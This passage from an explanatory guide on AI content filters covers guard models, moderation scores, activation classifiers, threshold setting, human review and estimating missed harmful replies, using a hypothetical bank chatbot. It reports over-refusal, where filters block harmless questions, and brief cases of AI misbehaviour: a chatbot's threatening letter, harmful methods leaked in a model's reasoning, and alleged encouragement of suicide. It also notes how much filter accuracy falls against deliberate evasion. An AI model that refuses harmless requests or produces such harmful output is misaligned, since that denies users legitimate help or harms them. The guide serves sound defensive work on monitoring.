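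If the probability of a 2 (unsafe) was below the cut-off of 70.12%, the code used whichever of 0 and 1 was more likely. The forum thread *Content filter and logprobs labelling a bunch of animal names* records a case where a developer's harmless completion about the Japanese words for mouse, bird, deer and sheep got a 2 with a log probability of −0.35437. That is a probability of 70.16%, so the completion counted as unsafe by 0.04 percentage points. Another user read the rule backwards and told the developer that the text had passed.

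Developers could not tell from a single label what was wrong with the text. OpenAI later introduced a separate moderation service. OpenAI's *New and improved content moderation tooling* describes the service as checking for sexual, hateful and violent content and the promotion of self-harm. The current version gives 13 scores, one for each category or subcategory.

A content filter's accuracy can vary a lot between categories. Recall is the share of unsafe outputs that a filter flags, and precision is the share of flagged outputs that are unsafe. Raising the cut-off usually improves precision and lowers recall. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) summarises this trade-off in one number per label, the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect filter scores 1. OpenAI's model scored 0.950 on sexual content and 0.875 on violence, but only 0.673 on instructions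 for self-harm and 0.637 on threatening harassment, the lowest of the 13 labels. The bank chatbot's letter was threatening harassment. Part of the gap may come from the test data, because this measure tends to be lower for rare categories. The results date from September 2024, although OpenAI published the document in June 2026.

An unsafe image can score 0 because several labels, including hate, harassment and sexual content involving minors, work only on text. If a deployer sends an image alone, OpenAI returns 0 for all of these labels. OpenAI has a separate classifier for images of child sexual abuse, but only approved organisations can use it.

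Filter scores mean different things at different vendors. Microsoft's levels describe how severe the content is. In Google's *Safety settings*, the deployer chooses how probable a category of harm must be before the filter blocks the text. A mild insult can have a high probability of being harassment but low severity, so "medium" at one company is not equivalent to "medium" at the other.

### Guard models that write a verdict

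Other guard models have followed the design of Meta's Llama Guard (2023). Its input is a list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's message or the assistant's reply. It generates its answer as text, as a chatbot does, and writes either "safe" or "unsafe" followed by the code of a category. Deployers can use the probability of the word "unsafe" as a score. They can also edit the list of categories, though this did little to improve most of the filters in the Bloomberg study.

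Studies of guard models usually report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a filter flags 100 outputs, 80 of which are unsafe, and misses another 40 unsafe ones. Its precision is 80%, its recall is 80/120, or 67%, and its F1 is 73%.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, compared 18 guard models on the same material. They had four language models answer 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, 57% of them unsafe. Two of the four were altered versions that no longer refuse, so that the test would include plenty of harmful replies. Three other language models labelled the resulting 5,000 exchanges by majority vote, and people labelled the cases in which the models could not quote evidence for their decision. These are the scores of some of the guard models:

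| Guard model | Parameters | F1 on prompts | F1 on responses | More common error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 7 billion | 39.9 | 34.7 | Misses unsafe text |
| Llama Guard 2 | 8 billion | 70.5 | 63.4 | Flags safe text |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 73.1 | 66.0 | Misses unsafe text |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 66.5 | 62.9 | Misses unsafe text |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 87.0 | 81.4 | Misses unsafe text |
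| PolyGuard | 8 billion | 91.2 | 84.2 | Balanced on prompts |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 8 billion | 88.3 | 86.1 | Fairly balanced on responses |

Llama Guard 4 did worse than its smaller predecessor. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same ranking on different benchmarks, and the newer model also took about twice as long per text. Llama Guard 4 can also judge images, which text tests don't measure. YuFeng-XGuard's lead on responses may be partly due to familiarity with the test material, because the unsafe prompts came from S-Eval, a collection that some of YuFeng-XGuard's developers helped create.

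Generating a verdict token by token is a slow way to classify text. An encoder, a type of model that processes the whole text at once, can calculate every score in a single pass. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes an encoder with 0.3 billion parameters that takes the category names as part of its input. Its average F1 was 87.7 on prompts and 82.7 on responses, compared with 89.4 and 84.1 for the best guard models tested. It took 26 milliseconds to judge a short text, compared with 426 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. The researchers work for Fastino, which makes GLiGuard, and they ran the larger models with a general-purpose library. Software optimised for serving many users would probably narrow the speed gap.

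For the hypothetical bank, this speed matters less than which filter makes fewer errors on its own conversations. A million replies a month is one every 2.6 seconds on average. In the same test, Qwen3Guard processed 2.5 texts a second on one graphics chip even when it handled them one at a time, so one chip could keep up except at busy times. The customer would wait about half a second longer. Averages over public benchmarks are a poor guide to how many errors a filter would make on the bank's conversations.

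GLiGuard also shows that combining checks can add false positives, which are acceptable texts that the filter flags. It flags a text if the overall verdict or any harm category indicates a problem. Compared with using the overall verdict alone, this raised F1 by 4.3 points on a set of plainly dangerous prompts. It lowered F1 by 4.0 points on a set from OpenAI with more borderline cases, because the extra check produced more false positives.

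### Guard models that reason from a policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, judges content against a policy the deployer writes. A bank might write, "Do not recommend a particular investment. General explanations of how funds work are allowed." The model explains how the policy applies, then gives its verdict. OpenAI warned at release that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still be more accurate, and that reasoning about every message takes a lot of time and computing power.

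*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) tested whether a content filter gives better verdicts when it writes out its reasoning first. Na trained two versions of a 1.2-billion-parameter language model on 127,465 labelled conversations, one to write its reasoning before the verdict and the other to give only the verdict. Averaged over three training runs each, the reasoning version scored an F1 of 81.35 and the other 81.42. With a smaller model of a different design, reasoning made the result 7 points worse. LeanGuard, a 0.4-billion-parameter encoder that does not reason in words, scored 82.90 with roughly a hundredth of the computation a reasoning guard uses.

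Na also found signs that the reasoning mostly justified a verdict the model had already reached. Having a guard model generate its reasoning several times and taking the majority verdict changed the result for only 5% of inputs. The model's internal numbers near the start of the reasoning already pointed to the final answer, with about the same confidence as at the end.

The gap was larger at a strict setting. When Na allowed each filter to flag only 1% of acceptable texts, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of the unsafe ones and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. The reasoning guard gave most texts a score close to 0 or 1, so its scores do little to separate the doubtful cases. Since LeanGuard is a different kind of model, the reasoning may not be the only cause of the gap.

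These results are a good reason not to use written reasoning to decide whether a message contains a threat. They are much weaker evidence about gpt-oss-safeguard, because Na tested small models on short texts with fixed categories. He expects reasoning to help when a policy has several conditions. Banks write policies like this, such as "No investment advice, unless the customer has completed a suitability check and the product is on the approved list."

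Liu and colleagues took guard models that wrote out their reasoning and trained them to do the intermediate steps in internal numbers instead of words. The largest version's time per text fell from 792 to 57 milliseconds, and its F1 rose from 83.95 to 84.91. A second, smaller model writes an explanation only if someone asks for one. However, the guard models had first learned from written reasoning, so the study does not show that they could have been trained without it.

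A guard model's explanation can help a reviewer, but the reviewer should not rely on it to find the offending passage. Wu and colleagues compared explanations from four guard models with the evidence their annotators had marked in the text, and found less than 15% overlap. Some of the mismatch is probably harmless, since an explanation can be right and use different words.

### Prompt, response or both

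A filter can judge the user's message, the model's reply, or both together. Suppose a pensioner asks a bank's chatbot, "Should I move all my savings into this fund?" and it answers, "Yes, do it today." The question is ordinary, and the answer on its own could be about something harmless, such as renewing a library card. A filter that scores each message separately would probably miss the bad investment advice, which is clear only when the two are read together.

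A filter that judges only the prompt can flag harmless exchanges. If someone asks how to build a bomb and the model refuses, the exchange is harmless, but a prompt filter would still record a violation. If a user asks how bombs were made safe after the Second World War, the filter might block the question before the model can give a good history lesson. A prompt filter runs before the model responds, so it can't take into account that a well-trained model often handles a dangerous request safely.

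Responses are harder to judge than prompts. Across the 18 guard models in Wu and colleagues' test, the average F1 was 75.8 on prompts and 70.5 on responses, even though the guards saw the prompt along with the response. The average was only 66.3 on the intermediate reasoning that many current models write before they answer. In one of their examples, a model refused to explain how to get a prohibited item past airport security, but it had already described ways to do so in its reasoning. A company that shows users this reasoning therefore has to filter it too.

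### Filters that read the model's activations

As a language model processes text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations, which also carry information about the earlier conversation. A small classifier can use these activations directly, so a second large model doesn't have to process all the text again.

*Safe Responses Matter* (Li and Zhan, 2026) uses the activations of models that accept both images and text to reduce over-refusal, the blocking of requests that the system should have answered. Its filter, OutGuard, treats an exchange as unsafe only if the reply is harmful, so an exchange counts as safe if the model refused a dangerous request or answered it with a warning. In each layer, a classifier learns which tokens matter most and produces a score. OutGuard then takes a vote across the most reliable layers.

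On one of the two models Li and Zhan tested, an earlier filter called LoD wrongly blocked 63% of safe cases, while OutGuard blocked 7%. Most of the improvement came from the new definition, since retraining LoD with OutGuard's labels cut its rate to 11%. However, OutGuard missed 5.5% of unsafe cases, compared with 0.3% for the original LoD. It also blocked many harmless questions that sound dangerous, 58% with one model and 63% with the other. That is better than the other filters' 71% to 100% but still far too many for a public chatbot.

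Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers (2025) used one model to filter inputs and another to filter outputs. Anthropic trained both on artificial conversations generated from a "constitution", a written list of what is allowed and forbidden. They mainly targeted help with weapons of mass destruction. In an automated test, the classifiers reduced the share of successful attacks from 86% to 4.4%. They refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased computation by 23.7%. Anthropic uses a model's internal activations to reduce the computation that filtering requires.

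The successor, Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026), has two stages. A very simple classifier checks the model's activations during every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier, which judges the prompt and reply together. Anthropic reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on ordinary traffic, using about a fortieth of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything. The system saves compute by running the full check on only a few exchanges. For example, if the simple check uses 1 unit of compute, the full check uses 100, and 2% of exchanges need both, the average is 1 + 0.02 × 100 = 3 units instead of 100. However, the misses from the two stages add up. If the simple check catches 95% of harmful exchanges and the full check confirms 90% of those, the system stops only 85.5%.

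Only someone who runs the model can read its activations. A bank that rents a model over the internet has to rely on the developer for this kind of filter, and the developer normally has to retrain it for each new model. Anthropic's low refusal rate also applies to a narrow set of topics that few customers mention. Filtering out bad financial advice at a bank would be much harder.

### Filtering a reply while it appears

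A company can hold back the whole reply until the filter has checked it, but the user sees nothing while waiting. It can instead check the reply in chunks and release each one after it passes. The fastest method is to show the text immediately and cut it off if a filter running slightly behind finds a problem.

These methods give different results for the threatening letter from the bank's chatbot. The letter might be polite for three paragraphs and mention the friend's children only in the fourth. A filter that checks each chunk before releasing it would stop the fourth paragraph, leaving the customer with three harmless ones. A filter that checks text the customer can already see might stop the letter after he had read the threat.

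Incomplete text is also harder to judge. "You can stop taking the tablets" is dangerous advice if the sentence ends there, but not if it continues "once your doctor agrees". A filter that checks only whole sentences avoids some of these errors but adds a short delay.

Repeated checks can become expensive. Suppose a reply is 400 tokens long and an ordinary classifier rereads it from the beginning after every 40. It processes

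$$40 + 80 + \dots + 400 = 2{,}200$$

tokens instead of 400. Filters designed for streaming keep their earlier calculations and process only the new token each time. Anthropic's output classifier and the streaming version of Qwen3Guard both work this way. Because OpenAI's built-in scores come only with the finished reply, a deployer that relies on them has to hold it back.

### Finance, medicine and law

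General filters have trouble with harm that takes expertise to recognise. In finance, for example, a "haircut" is the amount a lender takes off an asset's value to allow for risk. Someone who asks how to hide large haircuts is therefore asking for help with deception, though the question can sound like one about hair. In *EXPGUARD*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a guard model for such cases. The team, from the Korean university KAIST and the online bank KakaoBank, collected 2,646 technical terms from finance, medicine and law. They had a language model write harmful and harmless prompts around these terms, then tested filters on 2,275 examples.

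On the financial responses, OpenAI's moderation service had an F1 score of 0 and Microsoft's filter scored 0.6, while Llama Guard 3 scored 87.6 and ExpGuard 96.7. The two commercial services failed mainly because neither has a category for bad professional advice. A bank that relies on them alone therefore has practically no filter for its most important risk.

ExpGuard's own lead needs more caution because its test examples came from the same process as its training data, which gives it an advantage. The lead emphasised in the study is 15.3 points over a guard model called WildGuard on responses, but Aegis-Guard was only 5.5 points behind. Removing the specialised examples from ExpGuard's training lowered its F1 on prompts from 93.3 to 85.3, but on responses only from 92.7 to 92.0. Perhaps harmful answers use plain words where the questions used jargon. If so, a company that filters mainly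 outputs may gain less from specialised training than the headline figure suggests.

Bankers on the team checked the financial labels and mostly agreed with the three language models that had assigned them. No doctors or lawyers checked the labels in the other two fields. Some labels are debatable. For example, a question about making a risk-free profit from arbitrage betting is labeled harmful, even though the practice isn't always illegal, according to the attached explanation.

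Llama Guard 3 did so well here, when guard models caught so little in the Bloomberg study, because the two tests covered different content. The harmful answers in Choi and colleagues' test mostly came from a model complying with requests designed to be harmful. Bloomberg's list also covered ordinary trading advice and anything off topic, which are acceptable in most other products. "It will double by spring" is closer to Bloomberg's cases, so the bank should not expect a score of 87.6 on statements like it.

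### Common causes of error

Filters often react to words rather than to how they are used. Suppose a customer pastes in an abusive message containing a racial slur and asks a bank's chatbot how to report the sender. If the chatbot quotes the slur in its reply, a word list will block the reply, and a small classifier may well give it a high score for hate. A guard model that reads both the customer's message and the reply is more likely to recognise the quotation, and a written policy can allow quotations in complaints. Even then, the bank might prefer a reply that leaves the slur out.

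Zaratiana and colleagues list similar errors by GLiGuard. It flagged one question, about whether to ask someone out, as sexual content, and another, about the worst part of family gatherings, as hate. Training can reduce some of these associations. For an earlier moderation model, OpenAI generated sentences such as "[subject] is selfish", which were hateful if the subject was a group of people and safe if it was an object such as a black blanket. Adding 69,000 artificial examples raised the model's area under the precision-recall curve on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551.

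Fiction can cause filters to flag harmless text or miss harmful text. A murder in a crime novel can score as high for violence as a real threat, because the sentences may be identical. GLiGuard also missed some harmful requests inside long stories, where the harmless text seemed to make them harder to detect. More context is of limited help, because a working recipe for a poison is just as dangerous in a story.

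Filters generally have less training data in less common languages. OpenAI's transparency report says that its 2024 moderation model improved on the previous one in 98% of the languages tested. In nine languages other than English, including Polish, Vietnamese and Indonesian, it did better than the previous model had done in English. But all nine have tens of millions of speakers, so this is weak evidence about Welsh or Icelandic. Wu and colleagues tested 18 guard models in only Chinese and English, and 17 did better in Chinese on both prompts and responses, though this may reflect the particular examples. A bank with customers who write in Welsh would have to run its own test.

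People who deliberately try to evade a filter can often lower its accuracy well below its benchmark score.

Some apparent filter errors are mistakes in the benchmarks' labels. Zaratiana and colleagues found that "I need a hit man. Can you find me one?" was labeled "safe", while a question about why squids cannot attend university was labeled "unsafe". A vendor has an interest in blaming the labels, but these examples are hard to dispute. Such labeling errors are a good reason to ignore a difference of one or two points between filters.

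They also questioned the label on the sentence "Yes, that is the one", which the benchmark counts as unsafe because of the conversation it came from. No filter could detect that from the sentence alone. The same problem arises in real use when harm builds up over weeks, as Sewell Setzer's mother alleged in her suit against Character.AI. Each message may look acceptable while the whole conversation draws a vulnerable person towards suicide. LeanGuard reads at most 512 tokens in its standard setup, perhaps a page of text, and GLiGuard judges each prompt separately.

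A guard model can read the full history, but this takes more computation with every message. *Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026) tests a shorter input. Kim trained three guard models on 779 long conversations, either in full or reduced to a list of the user's messages, and tested them on 2,037 others. The list cut the average input from about 3,100 tokens to about 175. Qwen3Guard's recall (the share of unsafe conversations it flagged) rose from 55% to 94%, but the best result for NVIDIA's Nemotron fell from 99% to 88%, and for Llama Guard from 75% to 25%. The method was also sensitive to formatting, and Qwen3Guard's recall dropped to 34% when Kim numbered the list items instead of using hyphens. These results give only recall, and a filter that flagged every conversation would score 100%.

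The shortcut also leaves out everything the chatbot wrote. It might detect a user who gradually steers a conversation towards something dangerous, but it would miss a chatbot that gradually encourages a lonely teenager to harm himself.

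## Setting thresholds and measuring what the filter misses

A deployer has to choose the score at which its filter flags an output. The best threshold depends on how common unsafe outputs are, how serious each kind of mistake is, and how many reviewers the deployer can pay.

### Precision and recall in the bank example

Four measures matter here. Recall is the share of unsafe outputs that the filter flags, and precision is the share of flags that are right. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable outputs that the filter flags. Calibration is how well the filter's scores match how often outputs are actually unsafe. If a filter is well calibrated, about 2% of the outputs it scores at 0.02 are unsafe.

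The hypothetical bank's model produces 500 unsafe responses among 1,000,000 a month. Suppose its filter has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It catches 450 unsafe responses and also flags 1% of the 999,500 acceptable ones, or 9,995. Its precision is therefore

$$\frac{450}{450 + 9{,}995} \approx 4.3\%$$

A reviewer would see about 22 harmless replies for every unsafe one, and 50 unsafe replies would still reach customers. Reviewing every flag at two minutes each would take about 348 hours a month, more than two full-time jobs.

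The bank could choose a stricter threshold, meaning that an output needs a higher score before the filter flags it, or a looser one. With invented but plausible error rates, the results might look like this:

| Score needed for a flag | Recall | False-positive rate | Unsafe replies missed | Acceptable replies flagged | Precision | Review hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97% | 5% | 15 | 49,975 | 1.0% | 1,682 |
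| Middle | 90% | 1% | 50 | 9,995 | 4.3% | 348 |
| High | 70% | 0.1% | 150 | 1,000 | 26% | 45 |

Lowering the filter's threshold from high to middle catches 100 more unsafe replies and takes about three hours of review for each additional one caught. Lowering it from middle to low catches only 35 more and takes about 38 hours for each.

Precision is so low because unsafe replies are rare. If $\pi$ is the prevalence, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

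$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

In a test where one output in ten is unsafe, as in Bloomberg's exercises, the middle setting would have a precision of 91%. A vendor can truthfully report that number even if more than 95% of the flags the bank sees are false.

Accuracy, the share of all outputs that a filter judges correctly, is even less useful here. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) points out that a classifier that always gives the common answer looks excellent when the other answer is rare. A filter that flagged nothing would judge 99.95% of the bank's replies correctly, while the middle setting judges only 99.0% correctly.

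Two filters with similar overall scores can also make opposite mistakes. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested ten small open models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the acceptable items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of the acceptable items and missed 54% of the harmful ones. The four dedicated guard models in the test raised fewer false alarms than the general models did on average, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2%.

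### Allow, review or block

The bank can compare its three options for each reply by expected cost. Let $p$ be the calibrated probability that the reply is unsafe, and assume for now that a reviewer is always right.

- **Allowing** the reply costs $pH$, where $H$ is the harm of a miss.
- **Blocking** it costs $(1-p)B$, where $B$ is the cost of wrongly blocking an acceptable reply.
- **Reviewing** it costs a fixed amount $R$.

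Review is cheaper than allowing when $R < pH$, and cheaper than blocking when $R < (1-p)B$. It is therefore the best choice when

$$\frac{R}{H} < p < 1 - \frac{R}{B}$$

Suppose a miss costs $2,000, a wrong block costs $5 and a review costs $1.50 (two minutes at $45 an hour). The bank should allow replies whose probability of being unsafe is below 0.075% (1.50/2,000), block those above 70% (1 − 1.50/5) and review everything in between. Without reviewers, it should block anything above about 0.25%, where allowing and blocking have the same expected cost.

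The lower limit depends heavily on the harm of a miss, which is the hardest of the three costs to estimate. The $2,000 estimate is meant to include distress, complaints and bad publicity. If the harm were instead set at $50, the expected financial loss in the negligence example, review would start at 3%.

The calculation also assumes that the customer waits for the reviewer, which many customers in a live chat will not do. If annoying customers with the delay costs the bank another $2 per review, each review effectively costs $3.50, and the range shrinks to between 0.175% and 30%.

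Hu uses a similar calculation to compare moderators that work without reviewers. The cost per output, counted in wrong blocks, is

$$(1-\pi)f + \pi\lambda m$$

where $m$ is the share of unsafe outputs that the filter misses and $\lambda$ is how many times as much a miss costs as a wrong block. For the bank, $\lambda$ is 400. Having no filter at all then costs 0.20 per output, and blocking everything that OLMo-2-7B flags costs 0.206, which is slightly worse. On real traffic OLMo would probably do better than that, because some of the benchmarks include acceptable items that are meant to look harmful. But the example shows that even a filter with few false alarms can cost more than it saves when unsafe outputs are rare.

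### Limited staff, fallible reviewers and poor calibration

Suppose the bank has one reviewer, who can handle 4,500 replies a month. Under the cost model, her reviews save the most on replies that would be expensive either to block or to release automatically, not on those with the highest scores. Reviewing a reply with a 60% chance of being unsafe saves only $0.50, because blocking it automatically would cost $2 on average. Reviewing one with a 0.25% chance saves about $3.49, because blocking it and releasing it would each cost about $5 on average. If the queue is too long, the bank can treat each review as if it cost more, say $3, which narrows the range sent for review to replies with a 0.15% to 40% chance of being unsafe. The bank may still want someone to look at certain blocked replies for other reasons, such as when a user may be in danger.

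A fixed range works badly when the workload changes from hour to hour. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) describe the usual practice on social networks as two fixed thresholds, with people reviewing the posts in between. They propose an algorithm that sends a post to review only if the expected loss from deciding automatically exceeds an estimate of the delay that one more post would cause. It estimates that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. In their simulations, the algorithm did substantially better than rules that ignored the queue. A company can also keep simple thresholds and test them on a simulated queue first, as *QUEST* (2021) did for content moderation.

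**Fallible reviewers.** Suppose reviewers release 10% of the unsafe replies they see and block 5% of the acceptable ones. The cost of a review becomes

$$1.50 + 0.10 \times 2{,}000p + 0.05 \times 5(1-p)$$

The lower limit barely moves, from 0.075% to about 0.097%, but the upper limit falls from 70% to about 1.6%. Above that, blocking the reply is better than risking that a reviewer releases something harmful. If reviewers release only 1% of unsafe replies, the upper limit is about 13%. So when a miss does much more damage than a wrong block, human review is a poor choice for the most suspicious replies unless the reviewers are very accurate.

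The formulas need calibrated probabilities, which many filters do not supply. Microsoft's *OpenAI Content Filtering Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API* warns that OpenAI's moderation scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities", even though they look like them.

One cause of poor calibration is the mix of examples in the training data. A filter might be perfectly calibrated on training data where half the outputs are unsafe. The bank has 1,999 acceptable replies for each unsafe one, so if the two sets of texts are otherwise alike, the odds that a reply with a given score is unsafe are 1,999 times lower at the bank. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in the training data but 9 to 1,999 at the bank, a probability of about 0.45%. If the bank treated 0.9 as the probability, it would block a reply that it should have reviewed. A score of 0.5 would correspond to a probability of only 0.05%,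 which is low enough to allow the reply.

Filters can also be overconfident on the kind of data they were built for, as all six general-purpose models in Hu's test were. Temperature scaling, a common correction, converts the probability into log odds, divides by a constant called the temperature and converts the result back into a probability. The best temperature for these models ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. At 2.7, a stated probability of 99% becomes 85%, and at 9.0 it becomes 62%. The correction cut the average calibration error to between about a third and a sixth of its original size.

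Temperature scaling does not change the order of the scores, so it cannot help a filter that ranks outputs badly. Hu measured this by sending the half of the items with the least confident verdicts to an imaginary reviewer. The error rate on the rest fell from 17.3% to 8.4% for Google's Gemma-2-9B, but only from about 32% to 25% for OLMo. (Reviewing half of the bank's replies would take over 16,000 hours a month, so the test is a measure of ranking and not a plan.)

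An accurate classifier can still be poorly calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard was among the strongest classifiers it tested but had a relatively high rate of wrong verdicts made with over 90% confidence. A bank that trusts the score will never send those errors to a reviewer. Guard models that write out their reasoning can leave almost no room to adjust the threshold, as in Na's tests. For one such model in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), 99.8% of scores were 0 or 1. A version that gave only a label had an average calibration error of 4.3 percentage points, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5.

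### Chow's rule and learning to defer

The bank's calculation is a version of Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who wrote papers in 1957 and 1970 on classifiers that can decline to answer. In the simplest case, either kind of error has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of $c$. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule for two classes, which is to decline when the probability lies between $c$ and $1-c$. If $c$ is 0.2, the classifier should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. Setting $H = B = 1$ and $R = c$ in the bank's formula gives the same range.

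*The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are far off. They proposed setting a separate threshold for each class.

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every declined case, whoever handles it next. Learning to defer, a line of research that took shape around 2018, also accounts for how accurate that person is. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) gives the standard rule, which is to pass a case to the expert if the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. If the filter is 80% sure about a reply on investments and the reviewer is right about such replies 95% of the time, the reviewer should decide. The filter should decide if the reply is in Welsh and the reviewer barely reads Welsh.

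A system has to learn both probabilities from past decisions. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) introduced the first training method that provably leads to the best rule with enough data. The standard version of the method counts all errors equally and assumes the expert always has time.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, dropped both assumptions. Their system estimates the probability that each case is fraudulent and the probability that each reviewer would judge it correctly. It then assigns the whole batch to minimise total expected cost without exceeding any reviewer's capacity. With simulated teams of nine fraud analysts, this reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. Alves and colleagues also advise against training a model to specialise in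 the cases it is expected to keep, because it would have to judge the cases it is worst at if several reviewers were absent.

Reviewers also become less accurate during a shift. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose rate of correctly clearing healthy patients fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Their own system tracks whether the expert's recent decisions were right and defers to the expert less when accuracy drops. It beat the standard method on three tasks, including detecting hate speech. However, the experts were simulated, and someone has to establish which past decisions were correct. For a bank with a few reviewers, shorter shifts may be easier.

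### Why each category needs its own threshold

A missed swear word and a missed threat do not cost the same, so one threshold for everything will be wrong for most categories. These invented costs for the bank, with reviews at $1.50 and perfect reviewers, show how far apart the limits can be:

| Category | Harm of a miss | Cost of a wrong block | Review above | Block above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
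| Swearing | $20 | $5 | 7.5% | 70% |
| Threats | $2,000 | $5 | 0.075% | 70% |
| Bad investment advice | $10,000 | $15 | 0.015% | 90% |
| Encouraging self-harm | $5,000,000 | $50 | 0.00003% | 97% |

A wrong block does more harm in the last two rows because the customer needs the reply more. Someone who mentions suicide after receiving a letter about her debts should get an answer.

The filter's uneven accuracy across categories is another reason for separate thresholds, and *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) uses one for each policy. The thresholds still need to be set together, because false positives add up. If 13 labels each wrongly flag 0.5% of acceptable replies, and their errors are independent, together they wrongly flag 6.3%, or about 63,000 of the bank's replies a month.

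The last row of the table shows how the method fails for a rare catastrophe. Applied literally, it would require the bank to review any reply with more than a 3 in 10 million chance of encouraging self-harm. Practically every reply might qualify, and reviewing them all would take 33,000 hours a month. Nobody can calibrate a filter finely enough to tell whether the chance for an ordinary reply is one in a million, in which case the expected harm is $5 and the bank should review it, or one in ten million, in which case the expected harm is $0.50 and the bank should not.

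The $5,000,000 is also little more than a guess about the cost of a lawsuit, which is a strange way to value a life. An average doesn't distinguish many small losses from one that could close a small company. Failures may also come in groups, since a bad update can affect thousands of conversations before anyone notices. For such categories, the bank could reasonably stop looking for the cheapest threshold and use the lowest one that keeps false alarms tolerable, along with safeguards that don't depend on the filter. This is clearly the better approach for sexual material about children, where the law allows no trade-off.

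### Estimating what the filter misses

Reviewing only flagged replies measures the filter's precision but not its recall, because nobody reviews the replies it missed. It also distorts future training data, because people label only what the system sends them and the system then learns from those labels. Lykouris and Weng call this selective sampling. For example, a filter that never flags bad investment advice would never receive a corrected example of it.

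User reports help only a little in measuring what a filter misses. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run daily for over a year at Pinterest, the image-sharing platform. It reports only a weak correlation between confirmed user reports and the share of views that went to forbidden content.

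**Random samples.** The simplest method is to review a random sample of unflagged replies. Suppose the bank reviews 3,000 and finds nothing unsafe. If the true rate of unsafe replies were $q$, the chance of finding none in $n$ would be $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$q \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three. With 3,000 clean replies, the bank can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%.

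The bank has nearly 990,000 unflagged replies a month, so a miss rate of 0.1% would mean about 990 unsafe replies. The filter catches 450, so the sample is consistent with a recall as low as 31%. If there were only 50 misses, as in the example, a sample of 3,000 would contain none of them 86% of the time. A small random sample can therefore expose a filter that is failing badly, but it can't confirm that a filter is good. To show that there are fewer than 100 misses a month, the bank would have to review about 30,000 replies and find no unsafe ones, which would take roughly 1,000 hours.

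**Weighted samples.** The bank can learn more from the same number of reviews by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. Suppose 50,000 of the unflagged replies scored just below the threshold, and they include 40 of the 50 misses. If the bank reviews 2,500 of these and 2,500 of the other 940,000, it should find about two misses, compared with 0.25 in a simple random sample of 5,000. Because the bank reviewed one in 20 of the replies near the threshold, each miss found there counts as 20, so two misses give an estimate of 40 for that group.

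The bank still needs to review replies from the other group, because the estimate would leave out any reply that could never be selected. But a single miss found there would count as 376 misses and greatly change the result.

Dobi and colleagues use the same idea with a continuous weight, which rises with an item's risk score and number of views and never reaches zero. In three policy areas, their samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone. In a simulation, favouring risky items too strongly made the estimate much less precise, because a few items that were unlikely to be sampled counted for too much.

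Pinterest uses a language model to label the samples, which it says costs about 95% less than human labelling. When forbidden content is rare, the labelling model's false positives are a serious problem. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of items are forbidden and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its detections are false.

A standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen formula, recovers the true rate $\theta$ from the measured rate $\theta_L$:

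$$\theta = \frac{\theta_L - f}{r - f}$$

where $r$ and $f$ are the labelling model's recall and false-positive rate. If the bank used a model with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the raw labels would imply about 1,030 misses a month. The formula brings this back to 50. But if the bank had measured the false-positive rate as 0.104% instead of 0.100%, the answer would be 6. For events this rare, it is safer to have a person check everything that the model labels unsafe.

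Human labels are also the only protection against a labelling model that misses most problems. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied automated checkers for AI agents that handle transactions and found that they caught roughly 20% of the real problems. If a checker like that reports problems in 10% of cases, the true rate is between 29% and 56%, depending on its false positive rate. If it reports no problems, the result puts no upper limit on the true rate.

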